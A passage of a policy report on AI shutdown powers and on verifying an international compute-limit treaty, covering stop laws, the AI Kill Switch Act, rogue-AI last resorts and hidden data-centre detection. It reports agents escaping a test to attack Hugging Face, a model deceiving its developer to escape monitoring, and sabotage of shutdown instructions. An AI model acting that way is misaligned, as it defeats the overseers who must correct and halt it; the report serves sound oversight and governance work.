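If this holds for future agents, giving officials the power to order a stop will achieve little unless companies also build the means to carry it out. But the evidence comes from only 35 agentic incidents. Of the 30 that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Getting a car to recognise a hazard is a different problem from stopping a software agent whose parts run on several companies' servers.

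The finding about missing authority also depends on a classification rule. Perez had the models classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to 41%. Some of them arguably should, since platforms cannot reliably identify such content before people post it.

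The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. It tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. The models could also make the same mistake. When Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, five needed correcting.

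The overall figure of 80% is less sensitive to these problems. Nothing stopped the system in 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically. The database is a more serious weakness because it contains only reported incidents and favours recent and visible ones. If someone stops a system before it does harm, there may be nothing to report. If 1,000 such cases were missing from the database, including them would lower the share without a stop from 80% to 44%. The study is good evidence about how people stop systems in reported incidents, but it cannot show what proportion of all dangerous systems keep running.

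### What existing laws require

Perez also searched forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies for rules about stopping AI, and found binding requirements in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations and California's AI Transparency Act. The California act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters a licensed model so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

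| Law | Who can stop what | What triggers the stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers can stop high-risk systems they use; authorities can remove systems and models from the market | A suspected risk or a breach of the rules | No authority can operate the required stop button |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | Companies do not have to build a shutdown function |
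| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and the responsible agency can suspend or recall a system | A serious incident | No sequence for the stop or conditions for a restart |
| China's 2023 and 2026 measures | Providers and regulators can suspend a service | Illegal content, a major security threat or a refusal to correct violations | The rules cover the service, not the model or agent behind it |

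Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must include a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. A deployer with reason to suspect a risk must suspend its own use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The authorities can order the operator to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but may allow up to 15 working days to comply. Perez points out that these duties set the order in which companies inform one another but not the order in which they act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

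Korea's emergency power is faster as written, and it does not depend on the company admitting that its system is dangerous. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown from a company that cannot carry it out. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Vietnam's law, which took effect in March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agency can order a suspension if necessary.

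China's rules reflect its concern with controlling information. The 2023 measures require providers of generative AI to stop producing and transmitting illegal content. The 2026 measures, which cover AI services that imitate human interaction, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Of the laws in force that Perez examined, the 2026 measures come closest to specifying what a company must preserve when it stops a system.

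None of the forty documents provides for halts at several sites at once, and no law in force covers the chips or the power supply. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI discuss delaying or withholding a model but do not provide for halting one already running. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives the officials who receive a report the power to stop the model. The directive that removed Anthropic's models in June 2026 relied on export law instead.

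### Two American shutdown bills

California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to stop a model's training, the model itself and any modified versions under their control. Some operators of computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would not have covered copies controlled by other people, so it would have offered little protection once a developer had published a model's weights.

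The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the federal government order a shutdown, a power S.B. 1047 would not have given officials. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

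The bill covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that sum buys 50 million chip-hours. At 40% of peak speed, this is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times the European threshold. The same sum will buy more computing as prices fall, although the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year. The bill covers a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It could therefore miss a dangerous system that is new or unpopular.

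An order could follow any of four kinds of incident: sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

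Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue test has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, so it would have a strong incentive to obey. Lieu argued in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, but it would have a harder time arguing that an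 unreleased model was available to customers.

The emergency power also comes late, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, and companies have 15 days to report one. Perez adds that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the system. The bill applies to companies that offer AI systems, so officials could not use it to give orders to an electricity company or an independent service that the agent was using.

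In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House, but sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Identifying agents and giving them separate channels

Companies can stop an agent more precisely if they can recognise it. An online shop may see only a login and an internet address, which do not show whether the visitor is a person or an agent. Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers for AI systems, and Perez draws on their work. An agent would present its identifier when it contacted a service, which could use it to find information about the agent and the people responsible for it. If the restaurant chain's agent had an identifier, the chain could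 send that identifier to every supplier and ask them to refuse the agent's orders without cutting off its human buyers.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, also proposes separate channels for agents. A supplier might accept orders from agents through one interface and from people through another. In an emergency, it could close the agents' interface and still serve people. This is useful when nobody yet knows which agent is at fault, although it also blocks agents that are working properly.

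Separate channels and identifiers both depend on agents using them. An agent that controls a web browser can often use a website built for people. To enforce separate channels, services would have to check that their other visitors were human, and honest users would lose some privacy and convenience. An agent that is evading controls has good reason not to identify itself, so identifiers would help most with faulty agents whose owners want to stop them. Identifiers would probably not have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they could help a service notice traffic with no legitimate identifier.

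### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

If a dangerous AI system copied itself to computers around the world, the companies at the six sites might no longer be able to stop it. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined three global responses: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. He found none dependable, and all could do great harm.

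A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. People would lose electricity, communications and the services that depend on them, including hospitals and water supplies. Some computers would probably survive, and another nuclear state might mistake the explosion for an attack.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but no central switch exists, so network operators in many countries would have to act together. The shutdown would also cut off payments, emergency services and the communications needed to coordinate the response. Copies of the AI could keep running on local machines and spread again when the connections returned.

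A specialised AI could in principle be more selective, but to work everywhere it would have to enter computers without their owners' permission. It might damage those computers or escape control itself, and the rogue system could learn to defeat it.

A government could reasonably consider any of these options only if it expected something even worse, because each could itself cause a catastrophe. It would also need good evidence that the AI had spread beyond ordinary control, and that evidence might be scarce when time was short. Halting a system while it still runs in a few known data centres would do far less harm.

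### The harm a stop can do

Even an ordinary stop can harm people. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic when its lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the locomotive down, so nothing maintained the pressure in the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez uses the disaster to show that whoever stops a machine must also leave it in a safe condition. An agent that manages a hospital's supplies or a water system's pumps could also cause harm if someone stopped it halfway through a task.

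A stop can also be costly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. A court blocked the ban for treating every rig as equally dangerous, and the government replaced it with a second ban that had the same effect. One study that Perez cites estimates that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs. The spill itself may have caused some of these losses, but the example shows why stop orders should be as narrow as the danger allows.

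A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence for a stop should be. If officials compare only the expected costs, they should stop a system when:

probability that it is dangerous > cost of a wrongful stop ÷ (cost of a wrongful stop + net benefit of a justified stop)

Suppose that wrongly stopping a system would cost $1 million, while stopping a dangerous one would save $49 million. Officials should then stop it if they think the chance of danger is above 2%. If they could instead slow the system down at a cost of $100,000 and still prevent half of the harm, this threshold would fall to about 0.4%. Partial measures therefore let officials act earlier and on weaker evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would support this approach by having the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one of its abilities or switch users to an earlier version.

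Backup arrangements reduce the harm from a mistaken stop. Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the AI they normally use, enough to assess patients, authorise payments or supply water. Equipment that an agent controls should also have a manual switch that anyone present can use. Some people are likely to misuse such a switch. One British rail operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in a year.

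Aviation offers a precedent for restarting a stopped system. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before investigators knew the cause. They let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. The ban ended in November 2020, after regulators had specified the software changes and other corrections that each aircraft needed before flying again. An AI regulator could act equally early if its orders were as easy to correct. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show a continuing need, and name who can certify that the system is safe to restart.

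## Designing an agreement that rival states can verify

A government's order to stop an AI system applies only within its own jurisdiction, just as American regulators could ground the 737 MAX only in American airspace. A government that restrains its own developers will want proof that its rivals are doing the same, which requires an agreement and a way to check compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says such checks should rarely miss a violation and should reveal it before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

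Supporters of a halt have already drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed, with fifteen articles. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate monitoring and an Executive Council above it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this agreement does not exist. But governments negotiating a much milder one would have to make many of the same choices.

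### What to limit

An agreement could limit what AI systems can do, how much compute goes into training them, how many chips each country has, or what research is allowed. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but these are hard to predict before training, so they propose limiting training compute instead. Disputes over a numerical limit are easier to settle because the parties argue about a measurement rather than the meaning of a word such as "dangerous". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a numerical limit in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

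The MIRI draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it at the site |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at a declared, monitored site |

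The ban on new models starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is about 940 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to allow for better algorithms, which they say cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit three years from now would match one that needs 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today.

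For the same reason, the draft restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. It exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

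A milder agreement could leave research unrestricted and tighten the compute limits every year. Governments would find that easier to accept and, at first, easier to verify. However, if the permitted size of a chip group also had to shrink by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would fall below a single H100 within three years.

### Which sites to declare

If only the largest companies had to declare their chips, the register would cover most of the world's AI compute with little effort. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. But a cheating state would run its secret project on undeclared chips.

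The MIRI draft requires a declaration for every group of more than 16 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP using fast 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, the chips would need about five years.

Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap. Owners could keep their chips, although owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors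 would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

Military and intelligence computers are a harder case. The draft lets sensitive sites have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. Some such concession is probably unavoidable, but it gives a cheating state an obvious place to hide a training run.

### How much hidden compute matters

No register will be complete. The missing chips matter if someone could use them to exceed the limit before anyone noticed, and the time this takes is:

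days needed = threshold ÷ (hidden chips × speed of each × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip may count as several. The table uses the 20 million figure and assumes that each H100-equivalent has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% of that peak.

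| Share hidden | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 14.5 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 35 hours | 14.5 days | 145 days |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 14.5 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 0.001% | 200 | 145 days | 4 years | 40 years |

Suppose the parties want a forbidden run to take at least a year, so they have time to discover it. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they could tolerate a hidden group of about 7,900 chips. At 10^25 FLOP they could tolerate 790, and at MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP only 79, or 0.0004% of the world's stock. A lower threshold keeps models further from danger but is much harder to verify.

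These times assume that the hidden chips can work together, which would be difficult if they were scattered across hundreds of buildings. On the other hand, Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, and an H100 is about twice as fast in that format. A cheater who trained in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the times.

Total computing power is also growing, by a factor of 2.6 a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If that rate held throughout 2026, the total would reach about 52 million by the end of December, and 1% of it could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than six days.

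A tolerance for hidden chips set as a percentage of each country's stock would favour the country with more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If those shares apply to the 20 million chips, 1% of the American stock is 144,000 chips and 1% of the Chinese stock is 20,000. The United States could reach 10^26 FLOP with its hidden chips in 20 days, while China would need 145. Setting the tolerance as a number of chips would be fairer.

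Public estimates of the stock of AI chips are far too imprecise to show that 1% of it is missing. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times it. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' records, and even those don't show where smuggled chips end up. An estimated 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be more than 2% of the stock if each were as fast as an H100.

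### Finding undeclared data centres

Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways to detect secret data centres or forbidden training. They class the first five in the table as national technical means, which a state can use without the other state's cooperation. The next three require access to that state's sites, and the last two require agreed functions in the chips.

| Method | What it might reveal | How a state might evade it |
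|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Cooling equipment, deliveries, waste heat | Build underground; release the heat into a lake or the sea |
| Whistleblowers | Sites known to staff, contractors or neighbours | Keep the project small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | Build the site inside a power station |
| Customs data | A surge in chip imports | Make chips at home; use older ones |
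| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Undeclared or altered chips | Hide hardware; falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | More production than declared | Conceal production lines |
| AI developer inspections | Unauthorised code or projects | Move the work to another organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Chips that have moved | Fake the location |
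| Reports from chips | Forbidden uses | Alter the chip's low-level software |

Nobody has tested how well the suggested evasion techniques would work. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites of about 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect that sites below 100 could be quite difficult to find.

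Power use helps to explain these limits. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI says that a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. A site with 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 14 megawatts, while one with 79 would need only about 110 kilowatts. Satellite images can show the power lines that serve very large sites. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters and desalination plants, because their heavy power demand could conceal a data centre.

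National technical means might come close to verifying a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a group of 7,900 chips, which could reach it in a year, is not much smaller than the groups that intelligence services can probably find. They would be little help in finding the 79 chips that matter under MIRI's threshold. States would have to find groups that small through sales records, police investigations or tips from insiders.

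Under the MIRI timetable, authorities would start monitoring sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest could take two years. Scher and colleagues propose that authorities compare buyers' declarations with sellers' records, pay owners to hand over chips, and run sting operations against smugglers. The first deadline is realistic only if governments have located the large sites before the agreement takes effect, as Scher and colleagues recommend.

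Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret site has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 92% if 500 people know and 22% if 50 know. The draft would offer informants asylum, anonymous channels and protection from retaliation. Wasil and colleagues add that a state might stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so inspectors should interview them regularly in person.

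The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience of combining such clues. It compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and what other sources show, according to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). One of its databases searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day, and analysts check the results and use them in roughly annual reviews of each country. Krawec considers a similar database for AI highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. Epoch AI's public databases of chips and data centres already contain some of the information it would need.

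### What nuclear and chemical inspections offer

Rival states can inspect each other, create a new inspectorate or use an existing one. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms. In treaties with more parties, an institution carried out the inspections under 47% of them. Part of the reason is that mutual inspection becomes harder to organize as more states join. Two states need only two inspection teams, but 50 states that all inspected each other would have to arrange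 2,450 pairings of inspector and inspected state. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

These figures show what governments chose but don't measure how well it worked. They still suggest using mutual inspection for an agreement between the United States and China, and an institution for a wider one. The MIRI draft combines the two. Its technical body would coordinate inspections for all members and share everything it learned with the United States and China, which would also run their own checks.

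Individual mechanisms transfer to AI with varying success.

| Mechanism | Precedent | AI version | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories | States give the IAEA itemised lists of nuclear material | Lists of chips, servers and network equipment | No body has the authority to demand them |
| Cameras and seals | The IAEA has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place | Cameras and sealed cabinets in data centres | They show whether chips have moved, not what they compute |
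| Watching the gate | Inspectors checked trucks at Votkinsk | Measuring power and data traffic at the boundary | A missile needs a truck, but a model fits on a portable drive |
| Worldwide sensors | The nuclear test-ban organisation has a network of 337 facilities | Power, export and cloud data | Sensors abroad can detect an explosion, but much of the AI data would come from the suspect country |
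| Voluntary reports | States give the IAEA extra trade data | Developers publish incidents and test results | Companies choose what to disclose |

Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary reports as medium and that of hardware inventories as low, because inventories need a central authority. The ratings reflect how soon someone could start using each tool, not how well it would detect cheating. Inventories would be more useful for detecting cheating than a public database, because inspectors can compare them with the chips at a site.

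States have also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses, all in two-party treaties, and think a similar promise in a multilateral AI treaty would be new. But Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a multilateral treaty that has not entered into force.

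Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify broader weaknesses in the comparison. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would often have to judge purpose or danger. Inspection methods would also need constant revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely work. The MIRI draft tries to address this by letting the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council must agree.

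The third weakness is pay. International inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers may earn $500,000–3 million. Paying about 100 inspectors, the number in the chemical weapons inspectorate, at industry rates would cost $50–300 million a year. That is a lot for a treaty body but little compared with what companies spend on AI, and governments that took the danger seriously could afford it.

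### What triggers a special inspection

Routine visits cover only declared sites. To investigate a suspected secret site, inspectors need the right to make a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection in arms-control treaties. Limits on this right help prevent harassment and spying, but limits that are too strict give a cheater time to clear the site.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it. The MIRI draft instead requires every member of its Executive Council to approve an inspection. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Once the council had approved an inspection, the country being inspected would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and officials could search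 people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a Global AI Monitoring Network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with voluntary reports from operators. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and investigate anomalies elsewhere. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. They want to avoid relying on accusations because states have not requested challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator.

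The difficulty is deciding what counts as unusual. Suppose the network checks 1,000 sites once a day and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. It would produce 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. To keep them to 20 a year, it would have to raise a false alarm in only one in about 18,000 checks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this calibration to future work. A practical compromise would be to request an explanation after an alarm and inspect the site only if the explanation was unsatisfactory. A secret site might not trigger an alarm if the government controlled the electricity data.

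### Judging a finding and responding to a breach

Inspectors can establish that a building contains 5,000 undeclared chips, but someone else has to decide whether this is a mistake or a violation. A council of governments has the authority to order a response, but its members may protect themselves or their allies. An independent panel or court would be more impartial, although a powerful state could ignore it. The parties could let each government judge for itself, which avoids deadlock but makes it easier to act on bad intelligence.

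Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the complaint remained unresolved, the Executive Council could order more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But because the council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

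These deadlines are short for diplomacy but long compared with a training run. Someone with 200,000 hidden chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in 14.5 days, and 10^24 FLOP before the accused government had acknowledged the complaint. Inspectors therefore need to find undeclared chips before anyone uses them, which makes a large hidden stock a serious breach even without evidence of training.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that responses should match the severity of the violation, with a weaker response to small-scale smuggling than to an illegal training run. MIRI's most severe responses are "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could take them against any state, including a non-member, if it had credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and, except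 in an emergency, a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban against non-members themselves, but would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, the target was a much weaker country without nuclear weapons, so these examples don't show that the United States could safely bomb a Chinese data centre, or that China could safely bomb an American one. A promise not to retaliate would be hard to keep after such an attack. Between the two leading powers, the real penalty for a breach would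 probably be the collapse of the agreement and a return to racing.

A state might also leave openly, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. UN sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that left in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as off-switches that let each side disable the other's chips, licences that need several countries' approval, or putting important data centres in third countries. These would make leaving less rewarding, but a state would have to trust others with its computers from the start.

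### Criticisms of the MIRI draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a weak legal basis for the use of force. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Its authors admit they are "not well-versed in international law". They intended the text as an illustration, and real negotiators would rewrite it.

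A more basic problem is that the draft mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were too weak for ordinary use to bring superintelligence much closer. If Amodei is right that AI systems are now speeding up the development of their successors, inspectors would also have to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive controls. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, acknowledges that harmless AI activities are difficult to distinguish from dangerous ones.

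The draft also leaves the world's chips in place. A country that seized the monitored data centres on its territory could start a large training run almost at once, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely on other states to react quickly. That trade-off is reasonable for most countries, but the risk is greatest with the United States and China, which have the most chips and are the hardest to coerce.

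Other critics worry about what governments would do with the power to centralise AI infrastructure and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom far more, and suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being close, because if it is decades away, people would live under the controls for a long time without avoiding much danger.

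Finally, the draft treaty has no fixed conditions for ending the halt, though Scher and colleagues suggest some, including years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. The Executive Council could loosen the limits only if all its members agreed. This requirement would protect the halt from short-term pressure, but it would also let one government keep the restrictions in place after the others had concluded that development was safe.

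## Obstacles to coordination between countries

Governments could write sound inspection rules and still fail to reach an agreement. The United States and China would each have to believe that being in an agreement was safer than staying out, even though the other might cheat, use the inspections to spy or cut off supplies. Other countries would have to turn down profitable work that the agreement's members had given up.

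### When restraint pays

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain or continue their AI development. The invented numbers below show how much each state values each result, with A's score first.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Country A scores one point more by continuing than by stopping, whatever country B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and score 1, although each would score 3 if both stopped. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma.

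Now suppose that the two states sign an agreement, and that inspectors catch a cheat with probability q before it gains an advantage. The other state then resumes its own development, and both score 1. Against a partner that keeps the agreement, a cheat can expect:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q

This is less than the 3 points for honest restraint if q is above one third. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats, the scores become:

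| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| A continues | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

If verification is reliable enough, country A no longer gains by cheating when country B restrains itself. But if A expects B to cheat, A still does slightly better by not restraining itself, so verification makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. At a detection rate of 80%, A should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a 12.5% chance that B will. At a detection rate of 50%, that threshold rises to 50%. If the detection rate is below one third, A does better by not restraining itself even if it is certain that B will.

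Verification may also fail if states value sole possession of superintelligence too highly. If each state valued it at 21 points instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 90% of violations, and do so before hidden chips could finish a forbidden training run. But leaders who expected superintelligence to escape its builders' control might value sole possession at less than 3 points. Neither state would then gain by cheating on a partner that kept to the deal, even without inspectors. Much of the disagreement over whether a deal is possible therefore comes from differing views of how dangerous the technology is.

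American officials still talk mostly about staying ahead in AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The most promising answer to this fear is to divide the agreement into small stages. If the first table's scores were spread over ten equal stages, a state that cheated in the first would gain 0.1 points. If the other state then stopped cooperating, the cheating state would lose 0.2 points in each of the nine remaining stages, or 1.8 in total. Inspectors would be useful even if they discovered violations late, as long as they did so before the next stage. The approach fails if cheating in a single stage is enough to gain a decisive lead,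 so the states would have to begin well before either was close to one.

### Distrust of equipment and inspectors

States have good historical reasons to distrust foreign security equipment. For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that American and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and read its customers' messages through rigged machines. Swiss neutrality had helped sell the machines, so a careful buyer would not trust a monitoring device just because it came from a neutral country. China's suspicions about backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip come from the same kind of worry.

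The best answer so far is Cankaya's design, in which each state relies on devices it built itself. This requires Chinese engineers to work on the problem, but very few appear to be doing so. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chan warns that distrust could slow even these exchanges.

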